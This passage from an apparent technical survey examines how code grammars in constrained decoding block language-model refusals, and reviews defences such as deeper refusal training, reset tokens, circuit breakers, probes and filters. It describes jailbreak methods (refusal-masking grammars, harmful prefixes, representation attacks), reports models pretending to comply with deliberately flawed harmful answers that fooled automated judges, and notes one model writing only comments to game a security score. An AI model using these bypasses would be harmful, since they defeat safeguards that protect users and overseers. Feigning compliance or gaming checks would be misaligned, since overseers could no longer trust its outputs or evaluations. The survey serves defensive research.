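Some models also do this without any such system. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Many preferred to pretend. In a separate test, the researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws, and these fooled every automated judge that read only the output. Such fakes can waste an attacker's time and hide which attacks work, but they also make safety tests unreliable.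 The paper advises against encouraging them, partly because the dishonesty might spread to other subjects.

CodeShield's snippets are a milder case. Since the code is unrelated to the request, an attacker who reads it will see at once that the attack failed, and a judge is unlikely to mistake it for malware. The defence doesn't depend on fooling anyone, so leaving the refusal unstated adds little security. It mainly harms legitimate users, who would benefit from knowing that the model had declined. It is also unclear whether a model trained to return irrelevant code for one kind of request becomes less candid about others.

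### Substitutes that users can recognise

If a grammar contains no recognisable refusal, unrelated code is a reasonable choice, because the alternatives are harmful code and invalid output. But a standard Python grammar allows other responses, such as a program that stops with an error message saying that the model declined the request. Unlike a comment or `pass`, this program would fail when run, so even software that never inspects the text would detect a problem.

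Software can recognise a refusal only if the refusal has a predictable form, but a grammar can easily exclude a predictable form. CodeShield uses varied snippets with no common pattern, which makes them hard for a grammar to exclude but also prevents a calling program from recognising them as refusals.

A longer order of preference might reduce this conflict:

$$\text{refusal in prose} \succ \text{error with a message} \succ \text{unrelated code} \succ \text{harmful code}$$

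Honest developers mostly use standard grammars, so a wrongly flagged user would usually see the error message. An attacker whose grammar excluded the message would get unrelated code, as with CodeShield now. Model developers could use additional preference pairs to teach the model to prefer the error message first, then unrelated code, and harmful code last. However, the model might come to rely on the error message and lose some of its preference for unrelated code over harmful code, so they would have to test it under grammars that exclude the message.

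A simpler option for a hosted service is to send refusals through a channel outside the grammar. Substitute code would then be a fallback for when that channel failed or a host did not offer one. If the channel used a special token, the model would also have to learn to prefer that token to substitute code. CodeShield's pairs train it only to prefer ordinary prose refusals.

### Safe-completion training

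OpenAI's safe-completion training also gives a model safe responses other than refusal, but it tries to make them useful to the person who asked. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving only general information that is safe to share, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. In the second, it produces its own responses and receives a reward for each:

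$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $s$ measures how well the response follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ measures helpfulness on the same scale. A response can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for instance by offering a safe alternative or giving a clear, well-reasoned refusal.

The reward depends on what the response contains, not on whether the model refused when it should have. OpenAI gives the example of two questions that ask for the same information about igniting fireworks, one worded innocently and the other suspiciously. Its older model o3 gave full technical details in response to the innocent wording and refused the suspicious one. GPT-5 withheld those details even when the question sounded innocent, and suggested safer sources.

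Applied to code, this reward would rank responses differently from CodeShield. With invented scores for a malicious request:

| Response | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated code | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Program that states a refusal and suggests an alternative | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, so unrelated code, which has zero helpfulness, scores no higher than malware. A model that produced only those two would get no signal to prefer the harmless one. The reward does favour a visible refusal over both, which is what a wrongly flagged user needs. But if training settled on one form of visible refusal, a grammar could exclude it, and the model's remaining outputs might again be mostly harmful code.

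OpenAI compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when the intent was plainly good or bad. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers also judged the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

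The safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, a category that includes cybersecurity. OpenAI suggests that the additional failures were probably less severe.

None of these comparisons used a grammar. OpenAI built the method into both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, according to its summary of *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. GPT-5 still produced harmful output more often when Zhang, Lu and Li constrained its decoding. But GPT-5 differs from the other models they tested in more than its safety training, so OpenAI's two matched models would allow a much cleaner test. If someone ran both on the same malicious requests under the same code grammar, any difference in harmful output would come from the safety training.

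## Deeper refusal training and interventions on internal states

CodeShield teaches a model which code to write when it can't refuse. Researchers have also tried to make refusal harder to bypass, either by training models to refuse partway through a response or by changing the internal states that lead to harmful text. They usually test this by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer and checking whether the model continues it. A code grammar also stops a model from refusing where it normally would, but unlike a supplied beginning, the grammar keeps blocking refusals for the rest of the response. A model can therefore do well on the usual test and still write harmful code under a grammar.

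### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the base models they were built from. They gave each pair the same harmful answers and measured how much the two models' probabilities differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

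The opening of a response also strongly affects the rest. Starting the Llama-2-7B base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 68.6% to 2.1%. The chat model normally refused almost all harmful requests, but it produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty.

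Qi and colleagues explain this with the probability of a harmful answer $h$, split into its first token and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, and standard safety training does little to shrink the later ones. Human-written example responses don't normally begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what would have followed one. A mask can raise the first factor again by removing the refusals that competed with $h_1$.

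### Training a model to refuse later

The same paper proposes training the model to refuse after a harmful answer has already begun, which it never sees in ordinary training. Each example contains a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half of the time $k$ is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its general ability. The rate of harmful output fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token harmful opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a forty-token one.

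The protection weakens over longer openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models with harmful openings up to thousands of tokens long. A version of Gemma-2-9B with deeper refusal training still refused 47% to 61% of requests after 500 tokens, depending on the data set, while the original refused almost none. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers count among the deeply trained models, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The training was also easy to undo by accident. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate after 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

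*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports similar results for Qwen3-8B. When responses to 384 requests were started with harmful openings, the ordinary model produced harmful output 47.4% of the time, and a version trained with the paper's method did so 44.5% of the time. Most of the trained version's safe responses included explicit reasoning about safety, which a code grammar would normally exclude along with the refusal.

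Tests of this kind measure both how far into a harmful response a model can still refuse and whether the refusal takes a particular form. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues counted a model as refusing only if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens. A model that can produce such a phrase after 500 tokens of harmful text can refuse deep into a response, but it is still refusing in prose.

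### A refusal at token 50

Suppose a model has written 49 tokens of a malicious script under a Python grammar and has reached the start of a new line. Deeper refusal training has worked, and the model is ready to refuse. With made-up probabilities:

| What comes next | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | 0.90 | 0 |
| More harmful code | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Harmless code | 0.01 | 0.10 |
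| Stop token | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the model had never learned to refuse at this point, its probabilities might have been 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 from the start. The mask undoes the training here, as it does at the first token, because the recovery examples include no comparisons between harmful and harmless code.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. A staged training method raised this measure from 3.3 to 9.0 between token positions 20 and 100, averaged over three models. This is good evidence that the suppression extends deeper into the response in free decoding, but only a new measurement with a mask applied would show how much of it remains under constrained decoding.

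Stopping early is more compatible with code than refusing in prose. A Python program can end after any complete top-level statement, so the model in the example could stop after each one. If it stopped with probability 0.10 each time, its chance of stopping within 20 statements would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A JSON record offers hardly any such chances because it is complete only after its final brace.

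However, everything the model wrote before it stopped remains in the output, which looks like a finished program to the caller. A late refusal in a comment would be easier to notice, if the grammar allows comments, but the model could still continue the harmful code on the next line.

### Reset tokens

A model that refuses at token 50 has already written 49 tokens of harmful text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to retract such text by emitting a special reset token. The software then discards the answer so far, and the model starts again.

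They taught this in two stages. They first trained the models on examples in which an unsafe answer breaks off at a reset token and a safe answer follows. They then used preference training to make the models favor such recoveries over unsafe answers, and safe answers over versions that reset for no reason and turned unsafe. The second stage was essential, because Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts after the first stage, compared with 49.9% after both. With both stages, its unsafe responses fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model with ordinary training on the same data. When the researchers supplied a harmful opening, the attack success rate was 2.6% instead of 85.0%.

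These results depend on the reset token being available. When the researchers made the token extremely improbable by subtracting 20 from its score before sampling, the model became twice as unsafe. That model could still refuse in prose, but a code grammar would block both the reset token and prose refusals. In their tests against attackers, Zhang, Chi and colleagues assumed that users can't change the reset token's probability. A grammar supplied by the caller breaks this assumption unless the server exempts the token, as it would have to for unmaskable refusal tokens.

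Exempting the reset token from the grammar would not be enough, because the grammar would still block the prose refusal that follows. The server would have to lift the grammar after the reset or return a fixed refusal message, which Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention as a possibility. But a fixed message would turn every mistaken reset into a refusal, whereas in the original design the model answers again and the user loses only a little time.

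A newer method deletes only the harmful part of a response. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trained models to emit one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. When the researchers inserted harmful text in the middle of a response, these models gave harmful output 3% to 7% of the time, compared with 68% to 81% for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

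This could suit a mostly legitimate program with one harmful function, because the model can replace the function and leave the rest. The decoder would have to allow the two special tokens and move the parser back. Otherwise, if the deleted text contained an opening bracket, for example, the parser would keep waiting for the closing one. If the whole request is malicious, deletion alone doesn't help, because the model still needs something harmless to write instead.

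### Circuit breakers

The methods so far all need the model to emit something, whether a sentence, a stop token or a reset token. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method without this requirement, which changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer before it assigns probabilities to tokens.

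The training uses a frozen copy of the original model and two sets of text, one harmful and one ordinary. For harmful text, let $u$ be the original model's representation and $u'$ that of the model in training. For ordinary text, call them $v$ and $v'$. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \cdot \max\big(0, \cos(u, u')\big) + c_r \cdot \lVert v - v' \rVert$$

The cosine is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term pushes the representation of harmful text away from its original direction until the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the representation of ordinary text where it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ equal.

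The loss contains no target response, so the model doesn't learn to write a refusal when the circuit breaker acts. The circuit breaker only disrupts the internal state from which the model would have continued the harmful text, and the resulting output is often incoherent. The researchers also left the harmful requests out of many training examples and kept only the answers. This trains the circuit breaker to react to harmful text even after something has bypassed the refusal.

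A grammar can't reverse this change, because the mask acts on probabilities the model has already computed from the altered representation. In the example at token 50, a circuit breaker could lower the share of harmful code, which deeper refusal training did not change. The decoder would still return valid but probably useless code, which could confuse an honest user as much as harmless substitute code would.

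In tests without a grammar, circuit breakers reduced the average rate of harmful responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Another experiment came closer to constrained decoding. For 100 requests that would have led to harmful actions, the researchers forced the model to begin its response with the name of a function to call. Circuit breakers reduced compliance with these requests by more than 80%. They also increased refusals in ordinary conversations, from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for a Mistral model.

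Later work found weaknesses in circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate by directly altering the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for this type of attack on Llama. Schwinn notes that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks. When Sel and colleagues inserted harmful text mid-response, models with circuit breakers still gave harmful output 13% to 18% of the time.

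Circuit breakers also work best on the kinds of harm in their training data. Zou and colleagues found that training on a broad category of harm carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. A developer who wanted protection against malicious code would probably have to include a lot of it in the harmful training data.

### Circuit breakers under a schema

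*When Grammar Guides the Attack* tested circuit breakers on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 50 requests under JSON schema constraints. The circuit breakers reduced harmful output from 84% to 32%. Because the test was small and used JSON schemas, the reduction under a code grammar could be quite different.

The paper describes circuit breakers as training a model to end its response, which would make them depend on the stop token, but Zou and colleagues mention that token only as a possible target for future work. Their account makes the reduction from 84% to 32% easier to understand, because a method that relied on stopping would fail whenever the grammar blocked the stop token.

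The same test also measured how often the two versions of the model produced valid output for harmless schemas, with 50 schemas at each level of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 84% | 84% |
| Easy | 76% | 74% |
| Medium | 84% | 84% |
| Hard | 48% | 54% |

With circuit breakers, the rate of valid output stayed within two percentage points at the first three levels but rose by six points for hard schemas, so the paper's claim that the rates match to within two points is wrong for that level. With 50 schemas per level, six points is three schemas, so the rise is probably due to chance. Over all 200 schemas, the model produced valid output for 146 without circuit breakers and 148 with them. The results give no sign that circuit breakers reduce validity, although a sample this small could miss a moderate drop at any one level.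 They also don't show whether the contents of the valid records were correct.

Zhang, Lu and Li did not include circuit breakers, reset tokens or deeper refusal training in their comparison with CodeShield. A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because models with circuit breakers are publicly available.

### Reading internal states instead of changing them

A server can also monitor a model's internal states and stop a response. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the states that accompany harmful text. When it detects one, the software ends generation and returns a refusal message. Like other classifiers outside the mask, the probe can trigger this refusal under any grammar. Across five tests, the better of two probes reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful responses from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. The attackers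 in these tests did not know about the probe, so attackers who do may succeed more often.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found a stronger signal by using the marker that chat software inserts to show where the model's turn begins. When they added this marker to a copy of an unfinished response, the model's internal state at the marker separated harmful from harmless responses almost perfectly. A probe reading this state caught nearly 100% of harmful responses at every depth up to 2,500 tokens in all the open models they tested. It raised no false alarms on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, even in long responses.

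In another version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the marker, and the software checks them for a refusal. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after harmful openings of 500 tokens. The method could be particularly useful with a grammar, because the server could apply the mask to the real response and leave the copy unconstrained. If the model would refuse at token 50, it could do so in ordinary prose in the copy, and the server could send the refusal through a separate channel.

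Like other server-side checks, both versions can act too late, and the researchers did not test either with a grammar. The probe was trained on chat conversations, and malicious code may be harder to recognise early because a harmful program often starts with the same imports and helper functions as a harmless one.

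## Filters that read the request, the grammar and the code

A hosted service can also run filters that read text instead of internal states. An ordinary safety filter reads the user's request or the model's output. A constraint-aware filter also reads the grammar, because the same request is riskier when the grammar prevents the model from refusing it.

In the three-class example, the trained model responds to a malicious request with harmful code 2.7% of the time in free decoding and 90% of the time under the mask. If a service thinks a request has a 10% chance of being malicious, passing it on therefore carries about a 0.3% chance of harmful output without a grammar and a 9% chance with one. The service could reasonably accept the risk in free decoding but block the request, or check it further, when a grammar applies.

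Filters differ in what they read and when they read it:

| What the filter reads | What it can catch | What it misses | Delay and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, before generation | Openly harmful requests | Disguised requests, and intent that appears only in a schema | Short delay; needs only the text |
| The grammar, when the service compiles it | Harmful text in a schema, and rules that leave no room for a refusal | Attacks that use an ordinary grammar | Almost no delay if the service stores the result; needs the grammar |
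| The request and grammar together | Intent spread across both | Harm that appears only in the code | Short delay; needs both texts |
| The model's probabilities before masking | Requests the model would refuse at once | Requests it would accept, and late refusals | A few tokens' delay; needs control of the decoder |
| The code, during or after generation | Harmful code, whatever grammar produced it | Harm that lies outside the file | A wait for the whole program, or a running check that may act late; needs the output |

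### Requests and grammars

A request filter is usually a small language model trained to classify prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes an open-weight classifier that returns a safe or unsafe label and a policy category. Any host could run a similar classifier alongside any model.

Filters can add only a small delay, though Zhang, Lu and Li set them aside partly for that reason. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) timed two request classifiers in front of seven open-weight models. LlamaGuard-4 added 4.5% to 18.7% to the median response time, and the smaller Shieldstral added 1.1% to 3.1%. The replies were at most 128 tokens long, so the percentage increase would be smaller for a long program. Both classifiers, however, needed a second graphics processor.

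Accuracy is a bigger problem. *SpecCloak* (2026) tested filters on harmful coding requests written as engineering specifications. The most sensitive filter caught 98 of 100 but also flagged 21% of legitimate requests. In a more cautious mode, it caught 80 and flagged 9% of legitimate requests. Another filter caught 94 and flagged 14%. Most false alarms came from requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The filters flagged legitimate specifications no more often than legitimate requests in plain English, so they were not simply reacting to formal language.

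Auditing the grammar alone can catch a schema whose field names or permitted values spell out something harmful, but not the main attack on code models. Zhang, Lu and Li used off-the-shelf Python grammars, which contain nothing that honest developers don't also send.

A more useful audit would ask whether the grammar leaves room for a refusal. Let $P$ be the set of texts that contain one of a fixed list of refusal phrases. The audit tests whether

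$$L(G) \cap P = \varnothing$$

Software can always determine whether a context-free grammar allows any of a given set of refusal phrases. If it allows none, the service can turn on stricter checks. A standard Python grammar would pass this audit because the phrases could appear in comments, but passing doesn't show that the model is likely to use them.

Checking a request and a schema separately can miss an intention that is visible only when the two are read together. No one seems to have measured this for schemas, but Anthropic has tested a similar idea on requests and outputs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past separate prompt and output classifiers by making each text look harmless alone. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the output alongside the request.

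Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the single exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are very small. At the pair's rate, attackers would have found about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time. The argument for reading both texts together is stronger than this evidence. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the pair.

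### Checking for a refusal before masking

A service can also use the model's own judgement before the grammar suppresses it. The check would work like this:

1. The service gives the model the request without applying the grammar.
2. It estimates the probability $p_R$ that the model would refuse.
3. If $p_R$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the service returns a refusal outside the grammar.
4. Otherwise it discards anything the model has written, applies the mask from the first token and generates the code as usual.

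In symbols, the service refuses if

$$p_R(x) = \sum_{y \in R} \pi(y \mid x) \ge \tau$$

Unlike the free stage described earlier, this check leaves no text before the code, so it can't change a legitimate answer that passes.

The sum covers far too many responses to calculate, so the service needs an estimate. It might seem simplest to measure how much probability the grammar excludes, because the decoder already has the mask. But a grammar excludes friendly prose as well as refusals. Take the earlier requests for a script that renames photos and one that steals passwords, with made-up probabilities:

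| How the model would respond | Photo script | Password script |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly introduction, then code | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Code straight away | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Total that the grammar excludes | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A threshold of 0.9 on the excluded total would block both requests, while a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of refusal would block only the password script.

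Measuring the excluded total at the first token works no better. In an example in *SDialog* (2025), a model gave the token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while its most probable first token on harmless ones was "Here", at 0.26. Python accepts both words as variable names, so a Python mask might allow both and exclude very little for either kind of request. The check has to identify refusals by their meaning, which the mask contains no information about.

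The probability of one fixed phrase is a weak estimate of whether a model will refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would begin its response with "I can't". For a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered request, this score would rank the refused one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Using the whole distribution over first tokens seems to work much better. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) classified about 3,000 chats by comparing each chat's distribution with the three most similar ones. Across seven models, the method scored between 0.987 and 0.999 for refusals on a measure that combines missed refusals and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It worked even for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reveal only their 20 most probable tokens. But the harmful prompts were openly harmful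 and most of the others were ordinary, so borderline coding requests would be a harder test.

Some harmless requests also landed close to the refusals, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence supplied. A developer who asks a model to fix an attached file but forgets to attach it could trigger the check in the same way. That wouldn't be a safety refusal, but it would still help the developer more than a fix for an imaginary file. Reasoning models complicate the check further because they think before they answer. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty thinking phase to reach the first token of the answer, so their results don't show what a model would decide after thinking about the request.

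### The closest experiment

Howard and colleagues tested a very similar procedure for a different purpose, to preserve refusals at high temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random and refusals less reliable. The model first writes its most probable response one token at a time, while the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples normally from the original prompt. If the text keeps matching, the software returns the refusal. Replacing the normal sampling with masked generation would turn this into a check before masking.

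The procedure added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for requests that the models answered. A variant that also reads the model's internal state before the first token added at most 0.5%. At the highest temperature, the share of refusals preserved rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. The method used normal sampling for at least 98.1% of the requests that the models would have answered. Shieldstral, by comparison, flagged between 40% and 53% of such requests on one of the three benchmarks.

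The 98.3% would probably not hold for a grammar. The comparison with known openings missed between 2.5% of refusals, for Llama-3.1-8B, and 20.3%, for Qwen2.5-7B. At high temperature, most of the missed requests still ended in a refusal because the model could refuse when the software sampled again. A mask would prevent that later refusal. With the same miss rates, the model in the three-class example would produce harmful code for about 5% to 20% of harmful requests. That is still far below 90%, but the detector's quality would matter much more than it did in the experiment.

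The check would also miss a refusal that comes late. Suppose a long request describes a backup tool, and only its last requirement reveals that the tool should copy other people's saved passwords. The model might open with "Here is the tool" and decline only when it reaches that requirement. Because the opening complies, the check would apply the mask, and the grammar would then block the refusal. Howard and colleagues found that only 4.3% of the missed refusals began by complying, but they stopped every response at 128 tokens, so they could not have observed refusals after that point. Repeating the check on an unconstrained copy of the response, as in the work on markers described earlier, might catch some of these.

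The check also can't improve on the model's judgement. The service refuses any legitimate request that the model would refuse, and the check doesn't block harmful requests that the model would accept. In the data for *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Llama-3.2-3B failed to refuse 37.3% of harmful prompts.

There appears to be no published test of this check with a grammar. Someone could test it fairly easily by adding Howard and colleagues' procedure to the local models that Zhang, Lu and Li attacked.

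### Reading the code

An output classifier reads the code itself, so it can catch a harmful program after every earlier check has failed.

A filter that reads the code works best on a finished program, but then the caller has to wait. Checking the code as the model writes it is faster but less reliable. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives the example of a program that has not yet cleaned the input it receives from users. The program may still do so later, so nobody can tell from the unfinished code whether it is insecure. Malicious code is hard to recognise early for the same reason.

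Cunningham and colleagues' training data labels only whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but their probe has to score every token. If a harmful and a harmless response share the same opening, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. To avoid this, they gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, so it could score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not stop a response.

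The finished system runs in two stages. The probe scores every exchange with almost no extra computation, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without blocking anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness.

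These are the most detailed production figures available, but they concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier for malicious code would probably make more mistakes, because security professionals routinely write code that resembles an attack, while few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with those weapons. Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its "cyber" category.

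*SkillGate* (2026) tested malicious-code detectors on files that give coding agents instructions for particular tasks. Its own detector, which uses a language model, wrongly flagged 17 of 1,500 benign files, or 1.13%. Two tools that mainly match security-related vocabulary wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4%. Guardrails AI is a widely used collection of safety checks, but *Scam2Prompt* (2025) reports that the code-related ones look for patterns in text, such as a web address, and don't address malicious behaviour inside valid code.

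*MalTotal* (2026) describes a detector for public code repositories that analyses what code does. It sometimes flagged benign tools for system administration and automated testing as malicious because, like malicious code, they build and run system commands. It also missed attacks whose harmful part was in another file or in a package that the code depended on. A filter on a model's output would have the same weakness, since a caller can ask for a harmless-looking program that loads the harmful part from elsewhere.

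### How many blocks would be mistakes

Even a filter that rarely raises false alarms can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose 1% of a service's 10,000 requests are harmful, and its filter detects 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The filter blocks 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 198 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so about two thirds of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

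In general, if a share $b$ of requests is harmful, and the filter detects a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

With 1% of requests harmful, this gives:

| Filter | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (95% detection, 2% false alarms) | 95 | 198 | 32% |
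| *SpecCloak*, most sensitive filter (98%, 21%) | 98 | 2,079 | 5% |
| *SpecCloak*, cautious mode (80%, 9%) | 80 | 891 | 8% |
| Hypothetical filter (95%, 0.1%) | 95 | 10 | 91% |

Ordinary coding traffic probably contains fewer ambiguous requests than the tests in *SpecCloak*, so those filters might do better in practice. But if only 0.1% of requests were harmful, even the example filter would be right in less than 5% of its blocks. A mistaken block can also affect later replies, because Anthropic tells developers that refusals will continue unless they remove or rephrase the refused turn or clear the conversation.

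A second filter can remove many of the mistakes, as in Anthropic's system. If another filter with the same error rates checked only the 293 flagged requests, and its errors were independent of the first filter's, it would confirm about 90 of the harmful requests and only 4 of the legitimate ones. Real filters tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so the gain would be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgements of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the probe and classifier worked well together.

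Information about the grammar could reduce mistakes in another way. If only 500 of the 10,000 requests came with a code grammar, the service could reserve its most sensitive filter for those and rely more on the model's own refusals for the rest. If 1% of the 500 were harmful, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 10 mistaken blocks instead of 198. Attackers would presumably concentrate on requests with a code grammar, but then a larger share of the blocks would be correct.

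### Decoding rules that prevent insecure code

Constrained decoding can also make code more secure when the user is honest. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) used it in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* to prevent accidental vulnerabilities, such as a program that reads past the end of a list. Their rules would not stop a malicious request, because a program that steals passwords can be free of these vulnerabilities.

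The rules require some phrases in the code and forbid others. For example, a program that looks up an item in a list must first check that the item's position is within the list. The decoder keeps several unfinished programs at once. At each step it samples ways to continue them, avoids the forbidden phrases, and forces some programs towards the required ones. It then keeps a mixture of programs at different stages of meeting the rules.

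Fu and colleagues tested constrained decoding on 91 programming tasks covering 34 types of vulnerability. The share of programs that were both secure and correct rose by 9 to 17 percentage points in all seven open-weight models, compared with the same sampling method without rules. For CodeLlama-34B, it rose from 49% to 61%. The share that were correct, whether or not they were secure, fell by up to 12 points. Someone also has to write the rules for each task, and the decoder sometimes needs several attempts to satisfy them.

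They counted only programs that also worked, because a security score alone can mislead. One model with earlier security training scored 72% on security, but only 29% of its programs were both secure and correct. In one case it wrote only comments, which don't run and so contain no vulnerabilities.

Later work has mostly moved from fixed phrases to checks that run while the model writes. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors decoding to stop models from naming software packages that don't exist. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) lets the model revise code during decoding, because a model that can't retract a vulnerable line tends to write more code that fits the mistake. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* favours diffusion models, which produce the whole program together, so that software can check rules against all of it. Fu and colleagues tried an earlier whole-program method on one model, but only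 46% of the resulting programs worked, compared with 71% for their step-by-step method.

*SecReason* (2026) checks security rules during generation and inserts any warning into the model's reasoning, so the model can repair the code before continuing. To test the effect of false warnings, the researchers weakened the rules until they raised false alarms on 15 tasks that the models already solved securely. The share of programs that failed to work rose by at most 4 percentage points, less than when the model received the warning after finishing. This tolerance depends on the model and the user sharing the goal of secure code. If the request is malicious and a grammar blocks the refusal, a warning in the model's reasoning may not change the code.

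## What the defences cost in code quality

Fu and colleagues found that security rules can make more programs secure while fewer of them work. A constrained and defended coding service can harm honest users in three ways. The constraint may steer the model towards worse programs. Safety training may make the model worse at coding. The user may also get no useful program, because a model or filter declines a legitimate request or the model answers it with unrelated code.

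### Counting programs that work

Researchers usually run a model's programs against tests and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts passes every test. If a single attempt at problem $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the expected score over $N$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The choice of $k$ can change how models compare on pass@$k$. If one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, both score 50% on pass@1. On pass@3, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 87.5%. Pass@1 is the relevant measure for software that runs the first program generated, while pass@3 is closer to what a programmer gets by testing three drafts and keeping the best.

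Two benchmarks recur in this research. HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python tasks, most of which need only built-in functions. MBPP has 974 short tasks with three tests each. Both also have versions for other languages.

### What the constraint does to code

Early work on code grammars aimed to stop models from writing programs that do not parse. Zhang, Lu and Li cite a finding from SynCode, a 2024 system, that even leading models give some probability to tokens that break a program's syntax. A grammar removes those tokens, but a program that parses can still fail to compile. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* cites a figure that only about 6% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks, are purely syntactic. The rest break the type rules, so a plain grammar can't prevent them.

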